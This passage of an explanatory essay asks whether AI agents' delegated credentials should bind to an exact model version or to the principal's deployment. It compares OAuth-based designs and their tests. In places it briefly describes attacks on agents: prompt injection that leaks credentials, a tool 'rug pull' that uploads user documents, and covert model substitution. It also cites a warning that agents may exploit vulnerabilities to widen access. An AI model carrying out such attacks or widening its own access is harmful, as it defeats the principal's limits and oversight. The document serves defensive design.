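# Should an AI agent's delegated credentials name its exact model version or attach to the principal's deployment?

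## What a delegated credential is and what it can be tied to

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as comparing prices and placing an order, with little human supervision. Much of this work happens in systems run by others, such as a mail provider, bank, or shop. Before acting on the agent's requests, these services need evidence that it may act for a particular person or organization, called the principal. A delegated credential is a token or certificate that provides this evidence and lets the agent use authority the principal has given it. The grant is the principal's decision to delegate that authority, including any limits.

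An agent's credential often remains valid after its operator switches to a newly released model. Designers therefore have to choose whether to name the exact model in the credential, so that replacing the model requires a new authorization, or attach the credential to the agent service that the principal controls, whichever model it calls.

A firm might give an agent a credential to spend up to 5,000 euros over 90 days on office supplies from an online marketplace. If a new model replaces the one behind the agent on day 30, is the credential still valid on day 31, and who decides?

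### How the agent gets its authority

The crudest method is to give the agent the firm's password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists the problems this causes with ordinary software. The application has to store the password, usually in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, and the owner can cut it off only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other application that uses it. An agent may also exceed the limits it is given. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, consider a user who pastes credit card details into an agent's instructions and tells it to stay within a budget. The budget holds only as long as the model behaves reliably and nobody tricks it, so the researchers would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit.

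OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users let an app read their calendar, replaces the shared password with a token. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft revision, defines four roles. The resource owner, in our example the firm, can grant access. The client, the agent's software, requests access. The authorization server issues tokens. The resource server, the marketplace's ordering system, is the relying service, which receives the credential and either acts on it or refuses. The steps in the example are as follows.

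1. The agent's software sends the firm's purchasing manager to the authorization server's web page, with a request for permission to place orders.
2. The manager logs in there and approves. The password never reaches the agent.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back with a temporary code, and the agent's software exchanges the code for an access token and, usually, a refresh token.
4. The agent's software presents the access token with each order. The marketplace checks that the token has not expired, that it covers this kind of request and that it meets any other policy the marketplace applies.
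5. When the access token expires, the agent's software sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token. The manager does nothing.

Access tokens are short-lived so that a leaked one does limited damage. If the marketplace sets the lifetime at one hour, an agent working around the clock will use 2,160 tokens in 90 days on a single approval. The refresh token lasts longer, and the authorization server's operator decides how long. Hardt and colleagues mention a server that keeps extending it as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. A refresh cannot widen the grant, and before issuing a new token the server must verify that the refresh token belongs to this client and that the grant is still active.

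OAuth also has the authorization server apply the rules when it creates an access token. Afterwards, the relying service mostly just validates the token. A rule about which model may spend the firm's money would most naturally be applied when the token is created, which happens once an hour in the example, rather than at each order.

### What the token contains

Some access tokens are random strings that the relying service looks up with the authorization server. Others carry their contents with them, commonly as a JSON Web Token, a signed list of named fields. One for the purchasing agent might look like this:

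```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.marketplace.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.marketplace.example",
  "sub": "firm-4471",
  "client_id": "purchasing-app",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" },
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "exp": 1796083200,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "(hash of the agent's public key)" }
}
```

The first two fields identify the issuer and the intended recipient. The `sub` field (subject) identifies the principal, `client_id` the client software as registered with the authorization server, and `act` (actor) the party now using the principal's authority. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the `act` field and distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it is acting for the firm, whereas under impersonation the token identifies only the firm, so the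 marketplace cannot tell the two apart. If one agent passes work to another, the `act` fields nest, with the current actor outermost. The relying service must base its access decision on the current actor and the token's top-level fields; earlier actors are listed only as a history.

In practice, some deployments fall back on proprietary conventions for representing actors, according to the IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), a draft from the internet's main protocol standards body. The draft would keep client registration, principal and actor separate. Other designers put the agent's identity only in `client_id`.

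The `scope` field limits what the token can do, and `exp` sets when it expires. OAuth doesn't define any scope values, so the marketplace has to create its own. A scope like `orders:create` doesn't include the 5,000-euro cap, so somebody has to store the cap with the grant and keep a running total of spending.

This token has no field for the model. The closest is `client_id`, which represents the information someone supplied at registration, such as an application name and a web address. Since 2012, the definition of "client" has explicitly not implied any "particular implementation characteristics". The firm could completely rewrite its agent and keep the same identifier.

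### Proving possession of a key

The remaining field, `cnf`, ties the token to a cryptographic key. Without it, the token is a bearer token, which anyone who obtains it can use. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes how a client can prove with every request that it holds the right key. The method relies on hashes and signatures, as does nearly every proposal for tying credentials to software.

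A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a piece of data. Anyone with the data can recompute it, and changing a single byte changes the result. In DPoP, the client hashes the access token and sends the hash with the request so that the service can match the proof to the token. Hashing a program or a settings file gives a measurement. Comparing measurements shows whether two files are identical, but not how much a difference matters. Correcting a typo in the agent's instructions changes the measurement, and so does rewriting them.

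A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder signs with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key made the signature and that the data has not changed since. For each request, a DPoP client signs a small record containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and the hash of the token. The service checks the signature and compares the public key with the one in the token. A thief who has only the token cannot produce the record. But a valid signature is evidence about who can use the key, not about which program used it. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code running inside the legitimate client can produce valid signed records, and they treat that threat as out of scope.

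### What is inside the agent

The gap matters because an agent consists of a model and the software that calls it, and only the software handles keys. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a workload (a running piece of software) that repeatedly calls a language model and a set of tools. The purchasing agent's software sends the model its instructions, a description of the available tools and a list of supplies running low. The model returns text that selects a tool, perhaps a search for printer paper. The software runs the search, adds the result to the model's next input and calls the model again, repeating the process until the order is complete.

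The harness is everything in this arrangement except the model: the instructions, tools, memory and control code. Only the harness contacts the marketplace. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model any access to credentials, because hostile text in a web page could cause it to disclose them. This is sound security practice, but it means that the private key and the refresh token are held in the harness and don't change when the model is replaced, so signatures on day 31 verify just as they did on day 29.

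An agent's configuration is the model, settings and harness it uses at a given time. A model name may not identify the exact model, because it can refer to a model version, which is a single release that does not change, or be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer release. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026 describes `gpt-5.6` as an alias that routes requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page offers "snapshots" for customers who want to lock in one version.

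A model's name alone may not show whether it is an alias or a fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated release of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` has the same format but is a fixed version. In documentation from the Claude 4.5 period, Anthropic said that aliases usually moved to a new release about a week after it came out, and advised customers to use specific versions in production.

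So the change on day 30 can happen in two ways. The firm's engineers can edit the model name in the agent's settings, or the provider can move an alias without any action by the firm, which may not notice. Even a fixed version can change slightly in behavior. Anthropic keeps a model's weights constant under a given identifier but may change the software that serves it, including safety classifiers and sampling logic, and warns that this occasionally produces minor differences in behavior.

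### Evidence about running software

A signature alone does not show what software is running or where. The usual solution is attestation, which is signed evidence about both. In the strongest form, a hardware component that the software cannot alter measures the program as it loads and signs the measurement with its own key. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with an expected value. The authorization server can issue a credential if they match and refuse if they do not.

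Weaker forms of attestation are common. Kasselman and colleagues use "posture assessment" for the checks made before issuing or renewing a credential, which can affect whether the agent gets one and how long it lasts. They require no particular method, and the signals they accept range from hardware-backed evidence to plain assertions by the operator. A statement that an agent "has been attested" therefore means little unless the reader knows who signed the evidence and which part of the agent the measurement covered.

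### Five things a credential can be tied to

With these pieces a designer can make a credential depend on quite different things, and the choice settles what happens on day 30.

| Tied to | What must stay the same | After the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| A key | The private key in the harness | Still valid |
| A running instance | One started copy of the agent | Ends if the firm restarts the agent to make the change; survives if an alias moves |
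| A configuration | The stated model version, settings and harness | No longer valid, if anyone can detect the change |
| A deployment | The agent service under a named operator's control | Still valid |
| A principal | The firm and its account | Still valid, even for a different agent |

Exact binding makes a credential valid only for one stated model version or configuration. Deployment binding makes it valid for the running service, whatever model that service calls. Most real credentials are tied to several things at once. The token above depends on the firm, a client registration, an actor's name and a key. This comes close to deployment binding, although nobody had to decide against exact binding to design it that way.

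There is no official answer about which tie is right for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper that the US standards agency NIST put out for public comment in February 2026, asks whether an agent's identity should follow hardware, software or organizational boundaries. It also asks whether the information that describes the agent should be fixed or change with the task.

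### Renewing a credential without asking anyone

Exact binding need not mean a new approval screen with every model update, because a machine can reauthorize the credential. Reauthorization is any new decision to issue or renew a credential, such as the hourly refresh in the example. Re-consent is reauthorization in which a person must approve again.

OAuth lets the authorization server decide how often to ask the user for consent again. Hardt and colleagues allow it to prompt the user on every authorization or only on the first, depending on its level of assurance that the request comes from the legitimate client. When a request seems to need a person, Kasselman and colleagues would have the server either refuse it or seek approval through a separate channel, such as a notification on the user's phone. They accept a click inside the agent's own interface as authorization only if the server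 backs it with a grant.

A credential that names a model version could thus lapse on day 30, and the authorization server could restore it seconds later, after checking the new version against a list the firm approved in advance. The purchasing manager would not be notified. Alternatively, the server could stop the agent until the manager responds. Both are exact binding, but the second delays the agent's work and takes up the manager's time.

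### Day 31

Suppose the agent has spent 1,800 euros by the time its model changes. Under ordinary OAuth, the next order still goes through. The harness presents its refresh token and authenticates with its usual key. The authorization server checks that the grant is active and issues an access token. The marketplace checks the token's expiry and scope and ships the paper. Nobody has decided that the new model may spend the remaining 3,200 euros, because no step in the procedure requires that decision.

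Several parties could end or limit the agent's access when its model changes. The firm can revoke the grant at any time, if it knows about the change. The authorization server's operator can make renewal conditional on the model. The marketplace can also add a condition, since OAuth allows a relying service to apply further policy to a valid token. But these parties know different amounts about which model is running. The firm knows the model name it configured, which may be an alias. The marketplace receives a token that doesn't name the model. The company that runs the model is best placed to know what it served on day 31, but it has no role in the grant.

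## The case for naming the exact model and configuration

The purchasing manager presumably tried the agent out before giving it 5,000 euros to spend. Perhaps it found cheaper paper than the usual supplier's and asked for help when a listing looked odd. Supporters of exact binding would point out that this trial is evidence only about an agent running that model with those instructions and tools. If the credential stays valid after the model changes, an agent that nobody at the firm has evaluated can spend the remaining money.

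Updates to ordinary software raise the same worry, but on a smaller scale. Goswami (2025), in *Agentic JWT*, traces the difference to OAuth's assumption that the client faithfully carries out what the user wants. This was reasonable when programmers fixed the sequence of requests in advance and an auditor could read the code. In an agent, the model chooses each request while the task is running, within the limits set by the scopes. Goswami compares a scope to building access, which lets someone attend a meeting or renovate the fifth floor equally well.

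Goswami mainly worries about hostile text that redirects an agent and about several agents sharing one credential, but the argument also applies to model updates. If the model makes the decisions, replacing it replaces the decision-maker, even though the credential stays the same.

In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) proposes requiring an agent's identity to cover the model it runs and every tool it can call. Any change to these should invalidate the agent's credentials until a person or organization explicitly authorizes it again. Zhou calls the danger "silent capability escalation." In Zhou's example, an agent certified to write and test code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and existing identity systems still accept its credentials.

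With exact binding, the agent stops by default after an update unless a person or an automatic rule approves the new version. A firm that chooses this would rather have its paper arrive late than pay for an order it never wanted. It also gets a better record, because each token shows which configuration placed which order.

### Hashing the whole configuration

Agentic JWT adds a checksum of the agent, a hash of its configuration, to the OAuth procedure. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), a draft specification, gives the most detailed account. The first version, submitted under the same title (Goswami, 2025), was an individual draft, meaning one author's proposal rather than the work of an IETF group.

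1. The firm's engineers write a specification of the agent. It has to include the agent's identifier, its system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and the name, description and parameters of each tool. They can add a configuration block with the model's name and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.
2. A software library inside the agent, called the shim, puts the specification into a standard form and computes its SHA-256 hash. The standard form removes differences such as blank lines and the order of the tools.
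3. The firm registers the agent. The authorization server recomputes the hash from the specification and stores it under the agent's identifier.
4. Each time the agent needs a token, the shim computes the hash again from the current configuration and sends it to the server. The request also needs ordinary authentication, because the hash isn't secret.
5. The server compares this hash with the latest registered one. If they match, it issues a token containing the hash, with a suggested lifetime of five minutes. If they differ, it returns the error `agent_checksum_mismatch`, which it should log as a possible attack.
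6. The marketplace verifies the token's signature and confirms that it contains a hash. Comparing the hash with a list of known agents is optional.

The authorization server therefore does most of the checking, about 12 times an hour for an agent that works continuously. The firm has to register the agent again after any change to the specification. The identifier stays the same, the version number goes up, and the server accepts only the newest hash.

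Two of Goswami's choices loosen the binding. The configuration block is optional, so a firm can follow the specification and still leave the model out of the hash. By default, the hash also covers only a tool's description, so the tool's code can change without changing the hash. A firm can ask for a "deep" hash that includes the source code. The shim strips out comments and formatting before computing it, so adding a comment doesn't change the hash, but changing `x + 1` to `x + 2` does.

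### Certifying the model and the tools

Zhou puts the binding in a certificate, a signed statement that connects a public key with facts about its holder. Websites prove their identity with certificates in a format called X.509, which Zhou extends to agents. An agent's certificate lists the model's provider, name and version. It also contains a hash of the agent's tool list and limits such as which models the agent may use and how far it may delegate. A person, an organization or another agent can issue and sign the certificate, and a chain of such signatures leads back to a trusted root.

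The hash of the tool list is

H = SHA-256(list of (tool identifier, version, tool hash, permissions)).

For an open-source tool, the tool hash covers the source code. For a closed one, it covers only the public description: the name, version and interface. When the agent asks for access, a verifier recomputes H from the tools the agent has at that moment. In the prototype, the verifier is a gateway between the agent and its tools. It makes four checks and denies access if any of them fails:

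- Every signature in the chain is valid, the chain starts at a trusted root, and no certificate is more permissive than the one above it.
- The recomputed H equals the H in the certificate.
- The agent's trust level is high enough for the resource it wants.
- Nobody has revoked the certificate.

Adding even one tool ends the agent's access until the issuer signs a new certificate. The hash excludes the agent's memories and conversations because they change with every interaction.

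The issuer states the model's name and version in the certificate rather than hashing the model, and the verifier compares these with the model in use. The certificate has no field for the agent's standing instructions, so the firm could rewrite them completely and keep its certificate. Goswami's design always hashes the instructions but lets the firm omit the model. The two designs would therefore differ on whether a rewritten prompt makes a new agent, and possibly on whether a new model does.

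### Stating the model's name

A lighter approach is to inform the relying service which model is running and leave the response up to the service. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes this as an extension of OpenID Connect, the layer on top of OAuth that lets people log in to one site with an account from another. OpenID Connect uses an ID token to identify the user to a service, and the extension adds fields about the agent. The authorization server must include the agent's model (`agent_model`), type, provider and running instance, while `agent_version` and attestation evidence are only recommended.

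The authorization server writes the model's name, rather than a hash, into the token, and the relying service reads it and applies its own policy. The examples for `agent_model` are "gpt-4" and "claude-3-opus", and names like these can cover several releases. A token that contains only the required fields may therefore remain accurate after a model update.

Nagabhushanaradhya acknowledges that an agent's underlying model may change, but sets no rule for what happens to existing tokens when it does. If the model name changes, the next ID token would contain the new name, and the marketplace could refuse the agent, lower its spending limit or ignore the change. Nagabhushanaradhya reports no tests.

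### What the tests measured

Goswami tested Agentic JWT on a system of four agents that finds and patches security holes in software. A supervisor directs a planner, a classifier and a patcher, and the patcher needs permission to change code. Goswami lists twelve threats, including stolen tokens, impersonation and a low-privilege agent that manipulates a more powerful one. The experiment reproduced the threats with ordinary OAuth tokens, then repeated the same scenarios with Agentic JWT tokens. Goswami reports that the new design blocked 100 percent of the threat requests and added less than two milliseconds. The later specification gives the overhead as about 4.3 percent of the time OAuth normally takes to issue a token. But the paper doesn't give the number of requests and leaves the full results to a later publication, so it is hard to know how reliable the 100 percent figure is.

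Zhou gives more detail. The main test used a research assistant made up of five agents, with real calls to Claude models.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 90 ordinary runs with 630 tool calls | No false alarms |
| 7 attack scenarios | All 7 detected |
| The same attacks under ordinary OAuth | None detected |
| Added time per run | About 10 milliseconds in 60 seconds |

One of the attacks resembles the change on day 30. The certificate named Claude Sonnet 4, but the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the verifier caught the mismatch. In another, the certificate and the stated model were both correct, but the agent secretly returned text written by an attacker, so checking the tools and model name did not reveal the attack. Zhou detected it by rerunning the declared model on the stored input and comparing the results.

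The comparison with OAuth is less impressive than it looks, because OAuth has no record of an agent's tools or model to check against. Zhou also ran nine attacks as automated tests of individual functions, but says these tests show that the algorithms are correct, not that they would withstand real attackers.

A bigger gap is that neither author reports a test with a legitimate update. The system raised no false alarms in 90 ordinary runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.3 percent, but a firm that improves its agent every few weeks also needs to know how often a good update will stop the agent. Under exact binding, every update that changes a covered field will stop it by design. The tests also don't show whether stopping the agent does any good, since nobody measured whether a reviewer who looked at the new version would notice that it was worse.

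### Asking the user again

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) brings a person back into the decision, though for changes to tools rather than models. It extends the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data, to address the "rug pull", in which a provider gets users to approve a harmless tool and then alters it. For example, a wallpaper tool requests permission to use the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, the provider changes the code on its server so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads what it finds. The tool is still labelled version 1.0, and the user's software doesn't prompt the user to approve it again.

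Under ETDI, the provider signs a definition of the tool that includes its description, inputs and outputs, version and permissions. The user's software verifies the signature and, once the user approves, stores the version and a hash of the definition to compare with what the provider sends later. If the version number has changed, the software asks the user to approve the tool again. If the definition has changed but the version number hasn't, the software records possible tampering and also asks the user. Bhatt and colleagues provide working code and a security analysis, but no measurements. They accept that the approval requests will need careful design to stay usable.

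This might not stop the wallpaper attack, because the malicious code runs on the provider's server. If the provider leaves the signed definition alone, its hash stays the same and the user isn't asked to approve anything. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the tool's API contract, which describes the requests the tool accepts and the replies it gives. This would catch a changed interface, but not malicious code behind an unchanged one. Enforcing the original permissions looks more promising here, since the user never gave the tool access to any documents.

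### Harmless changes and hidden ones

The main objection to exact binding is that a hash doesn't track the changes that matter. Correcting a typo in the agent's instructions changes the hash and stops the agent, but the hash stays the same when a provider changes a hosted model without renaming it.

Supporters can reply that nobody knows even a typo correction is harmless until someone has checked it, and that a few words in a prompt can matter a great deal. The interruption can also be short. Goswami suggests that the firm's deployment pipeline, which installs new software automatically, could register each new version. Zhou proposes short-lived certificates that renew automatically, and wildcards such as `web_search@^2.0`, which would let a tool move to a later 2.x release without a new signature. By Zhou's estimate, an agent with ten tools that change weekly needs about 520 certificate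 operations a year, each taking less than a tenth of a millisecond.

Having the pipeline that installs a new model also register it removes the delay, but it weakens much of the original argument. The check will still catch an intruder who changes the agent some other way, but it won't make anyone evaluate the new model. Zhou required explicit authorization by a person or organization, and 520 automatic renewals are not the same as 520 explicit authorizations. At a minute each, explicit authorizations would take someone almost nine hours a year for a single agent. The firm could instead have the pipeline run a set of trial purchases and register the new version only if it passes. That would preserve more of the case for exact binding, but neither author specifies such a test.

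Frequent updates also cause a practical problem in Goswami's design. Firms often install a new version on a few machines first, but the server accepts only the latest hash, so registering the new version cuts off every copy still running the old one. Returning to the old version may also fail, because restoring its configuration produces the same hash as before, and the server rejects that registration if it still holds the old record.

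The objection is harder to answer when changes are hidden. If a configuration contains an alias such as `gpt-5.6`, the shim hashes only the alias text, so the hash stays the same when OpenAI points the alias at a different release. The hash also covers the prompt template but not the text from users and tools that the agent inserts into it at runtime. Goswami concedes that it is difficult to tell legitimate text from an injected command at that point, and that the proposed safeguard needs testing in a wider range of real situations.

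A stronger measurement of the agent's software doesn't solve this. Because a key can't show which program used it, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, put a cryptographic commitment to the agent's program and a hash of its security profile into the agent's identity, and record both on a blockchain. The agent then shows a verifier that the committed program ran, using a zero-knowledge proof that doesn't reveal the program's private data. This removes a weakness of Agentic JWT, in which the server essentially relies on the shim to report the hash accurately.

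The owner can record a new version without registering again. In tests on an Ethereum test network, an update used 128,837 gas (Ethereum's unit of computation), against 507,763 for the original registration. But the program calls the language model as a remote service, so the commitment doesn't cover the model. Lin and colleagues add a proof that a reply came from a particular server, for instance OpenAI's. This shows which company answered, but not which of its models produced the reply.

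The best available remedy is to configure a fixed version instead of an alias. Goswami's sample configuration does this with `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022`, which includes a release date. The hash then changes whenever the firm moves to another release, but the firm still depends on the provider not to change the model behind that name. Zhou accepts that the provider of a closed model could change it without changing the public description. Zhou relies on rerunning the model to detect this, and lists model substitution among the attacks that the system misses without those reruns. Comparing names caught the switch to Haiku, but it can't catch an agent or a provider that gives the wrong name.

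### The purchasing agent on day 31

The agent has spent 1,800 euros, and the model changed on day 30. What happens to the remaining 3,200 euros depends on the design and on how the change came about.

| Design | The firm's engineers edited the model name | The provider moved an alias |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic JWT, with the model in the hash | No new tokens until the firm registers the agent again | Orders continue |
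| Agentic JWT, with the model left out | Orders continue | Orders continue |
| Zhou's certificate | No access until the issuer signs a new certificate | Orders continue, unless a rerun exposes the change |
| OIDC-A | The marketplace sees the new name and applies its own policy | Orders probably continue, since the name is the same |

ETDI would ask the manager for approval only if the definition of the ordering tool had changed as well.

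In the first row's case, if the engineers edit the name, the agent's last token expires within five minutes and the server refuses to issue another. The deployment pipeline can register the new configuration almost immediately. If the firm reserves that step for the manager, the manager sees only a new model name and a different hash, and can't tell from them whether the new model is good at buying office supplies.

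If the provider pointed an alias to a different model, the hash on day 31 is still the same as on day 29. The server therefore issues the token, which lets a model the manager never tried spend 3,200 euros, and the marketplace ships the paper.

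## The case for tying credentials to the principal's deployment

Exact binding stopped the purchasing agent when the firm's own engineers changed the model, but not when the provider moved an alias. Supporters of deployment binding can reasonably reply that the credential should identify the firm's agent service and leave the choice of model to the firm, because the firm set up the agent, runs it and pays for what it buys.

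### Who answers for the agent

Much of the case concerns who is responsible for what the agent does. If the agent orders 400 boxes of the wrong paper, the marketplace needs someone to bill and someone who can shut the agent off. A model can't be billed or shut the agent off, and the company that provides it isn't a party to the delegation. When a firm replaces its purchasing clerk, it keeps its account with the supplier, and supporters would similarly let a deployment keep its credentials when its model changes.

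NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, supports the first half of this argument. Fisher and Galluzzo want every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system operating it. They mainly object to people sharing their passwords with agents, because nobody can then establish whether the person or the agent acted. This matters most in areas such as finance and health, where a party must not be able to deny a transaction later. Booth and colleagues had already proposed linking agents to specific users, so that someone remains accountable for what automated systems do.

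Neither document settles what should happen after a model update. Fisher and Galluzzo don't discuss changes of model. Booth and colleagues ask whether authorization policies can change when an agent's context does, such as when it gains access to new tools. A new model is arguably a bigger change than a new tool, so their question is also compatible with tying credentials to an exact model version.

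According to NIST, businesses and identity vendors broadly agree that agents need their own identities. SpruceID, a company that responded to the concept paper, builds identity wallets and digital credential software, and wrote that it had designed them for this kind of delegation problem. Vendors have an interest in an answer that uses their existing products, although that doesn't make the answer wrong.

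Deployment binding also works sensibly when someone copies an agent. Suppose a former employee takes the agent's instructions and its record of past orders, and runs them at home on the same model. The copy would probably shop much as the original does, and its configuration could even have the same hash. But it couldn't spend the firm's money, because the agent's authority comes from the firm and the employee doesn't have the firm's keys. This, however, is an argument only against designs that would accept a matching hash as sufficient proof. Goswami's server also requires ordinary authentication, so it would reject the copy too.

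### Limits that hold for any model

Knowing who is responsible helps after something has gone wrong, but to keep the damage small, supporters rely on limits that the model can't change. South and colleagues, for example, preferred a spending limit enforced by the booking service to one written in the agent's instructions. NIST likewise warns that safeguards built only into the model can't yet handle the security problems that agents create.

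A scope like `orders:create` is too coarse for this purpose. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that lets a client request more specific permissions. The purchasing agent could ask for permission to order office supplies worth up to 5,000 euros, and the marketplace could enforce both the product category and the spending limit.

A large marketplace handles each order with several internal services. If an access token leaks as it passes among them, a thief could use it to place other orders. To prevent this, Kasselman and colleagues would also have the marketplace exchange the access token for a transaction token, which is valid for one transaction with fixed details. If the agent orders paper for 240 euros, a thief who finds the transaction token in a log can't use it to charge 2,400 euros.

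The cap limits the agent to spending 3,200 euros after day 30, whichever model it uses. The marketplace doesn't have to know which model is running or trust anyone to report it. This is an advantage over exact binding, which fails when a model alias starts pointing to a different version. Some designs build on this by writing a fixed outer limit, called an effect ceiling, into the grant.

Caps don't limit every harm, though. An agent that can send email in the manager's name could insult a customer or disclose a confidential price list without exceeding its permissions, and a limit of 20 messages a day wouldn't help much. Even in the purchasing example, the agent could waste the whole 3,200 euros on paper that nobody needs. Limits set the worst case, but how often the agent comes close to it still depends on the model.

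A more capable model might also find ways around the limits. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may gain more access by exploiting vulnerabilities or using credentials that someone forgot to delete. Limits that worked on one model for 30 days may therefore not work on its successor, so the marketplace has some reason to care about the version even if it enforces the cap perfectly.

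### One identity through many updates

If the firm updates its agent every two weeks, the agent will use seven configurations in 90 days. If each had its own identity, the marketplace would have seven short order histories instead of one, and each update would reset any reputation the agent had earned. The firm might also have to revoke several identities to be sure of stopping the agent.

A stable identifier avoids this. Kasselman and colleagues want auditors to be able to trace who did what, with what authorization, and why access changed over time. They also require services to enforce a revocation without undue delay and to stop using any saved token that is no longer valid. Services can do this more easily when the revocation notice and the tokens refer to the same agent.

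But an agent can keep its name while losing its credentials, as happens in Goswami's design when the hash changes. The need for continuous records is therefore a good argument for stable identifiers but a much weaker one for credentials that survive every update. A history shared across models can also mislead. If the marketplace raises the agent's order limit after a month without complaints, a model that replaces the old one on day 31 inherits the higher limit without having placed any of those orders.

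### How AIMS identifies an agent

The most detailed design along these lines is the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which Kasselman and colleagues set out in their draft. They work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. In October, NIST used the same phrase in the title of its second post on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

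The IETF's WIMSE group, which works on identity for software that runs across several systems, adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and had replaced it with a group document, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, by September 2026. Adoption means the group has taken on the work, but the text can still change a good deal and may never become a standard. The description here follows the July 2026 version.

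IDPro's *Assembly Required* recounts how the draft came about and gives its thesis as "agents are workloads". The people behind the draft had grown tired of proposals that reinvented token formats and other things that already worked at enormous scale. They thought the standards for agents largely existed and needed putting together.

If we treat the agent as a workload, the model is one of the external services that the agent's software calls, and changing the model is like changing a supplier. The agent has to identify itself to the model's provider and have permission to use the model, much as it does with the marketplace.

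Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which looks like a web address. It can come from SPIFFE, a widely used system for naming running software, as in `spiffe://firm.example/purchasing-agent`. Here `firm.example` names the trust domain, the firm, within which the identifier is unique. The identifier must stay the same for the lifetime of the workload's identity, because permissions, delegation and audit records depend on it.

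For the purchasing agent, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The firm starts the agent's software. A provisioning component, which issues credentials, collects signals about it, such as which program is running and on which server.
2. If the signals satisfy the firm's policy, the component issues a short-lived credential that connects the agent's identifier to a cryptographic key.
3. The purchasing manager approves the agent's access on the authorization server's web page, as in ordinary OAuth.
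4. The agent's software identifies itself to the authorization server with the credential from step 2 and receives an access token. The token gives the agent's identifier as `client_id` and the firm's as `sub`.
5. Before the credential from step 2 expires, the component can check the signals again and issue a replacement.

The purchasing manager takes part only in step 3. Kasselman and colleagues want provisioning to run automatically, and they expect short-lived credentials to remove much of the need for explicit revocation. To stop the agent, the firm can refuse to renew its credential and wait for the current one to expire. Any access token the agent already holds also remains usable until it expires, unless the firm or the marketplace revokes it.

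### Where AIMS could take account of a new model

The posture assessment in steps 2 and 5 is the obvious place to check the model. Kasselman and colleagues list the agent's configuration and measurements of its software among the signals, so the firm could add the model's name. It could then give a new model credentials that last five minutes instead of a day. The assessment's result can also change which identifier the credential names, so the firm could treat the updated agent as a new workload, which comes close to exact binding.

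AIMS therefore permits exact binding but doesn't require it. Kasselman and colleagues say that a single signal may be enough, depending on the risk. A firm that checks only which server the agent runs on could satisfy the framework. Its agent would then renew its credentials after a model update just as before.

The firm could also control updates through model permissions. In AIMS, an authorization system decides which models an agent may call, so the firm could allow the purchasing agent to call only models the firm has tested. If an engineer entered an untested model's name, the agent's calls would fail and it would stop before placing an order. Kasselman and colleagues don't discuss controlling updates this way, but it fits their design and needs no cooperation from the marketplace. Like hashing the configuration, though, it wouldn't detect that an existing alias now points to a different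 model version.

Kasselman and colleagues also let any participant subscribe to notices of security events, such as a revoked session or a change in an agent's risk level. A service that receives one should reduce the agent's access, get new tokens or check its policy again. Notices of model changes would fit this system well, although they aren't among the examples given. Somebody would have to send them, and for an alias the provider is most likely to know about the change.

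A new model may also change what access the agent requests. In AIMS, the agent receives a mission, usually in ordinary language, and a person or system must work out what access the mission requires before the agent requests any. Kasselman and colleagues do not specify how. If the model does this, its successor could read "keep the office stocked" more broadly and also request access to the firm's supplier contracts. The authorization server would have to detect that this request exceeded the original grant.

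In AIMS, Kasselman and colleagues require logs to include the agent's identifier, the user or system it acts for, what it tried to do, the decision, the time and any posture result that influenced the decision, but not the model. If the firm's posture check doesn't cover the model, the entries for day 31 will look just like those for day 29. An investigator could follow the agent's actions across the update without learning that it had happened. A separate field such as Nagabhushanaradhya's `agent_model` could record the model without changing the agent's identity.

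### When a platform runs the agent

Many firms will rent an agent instead of running one. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS to platforms that host many agents for each customer, perhaps one for every chat channel or code repository. Such an agent may last for months, but the employee who creates it usually can't issue credentials for the services the agent needs. Firms therefore use one credential for all their agents, so the services can't distinguish one agent's actions from another's.

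Under Carleton's proposal, an administrator at the firm tells the marketplace's authorization server once to trust the platform's issuer, which signs statements about that firm's agents. Whenever an agent needs an access token, the platform signs a new statement about it. Adapted to the purchasing agent, Carleton's example would look something like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://firm-4471.agents.platform.example",
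  "sub": "wimse://firm-4471.agents.platform.example/agent/7f3d9a2e",
  "aud": "https://auth.marketplace.example",
  "iat": 1796079600,
  "exp": 1796079900,
  "jti": "(unique number)",
  "name": "Purchasing Agent",
  "namespace": "firm-4471/office",
  "roles": ["buyer"]
}
```

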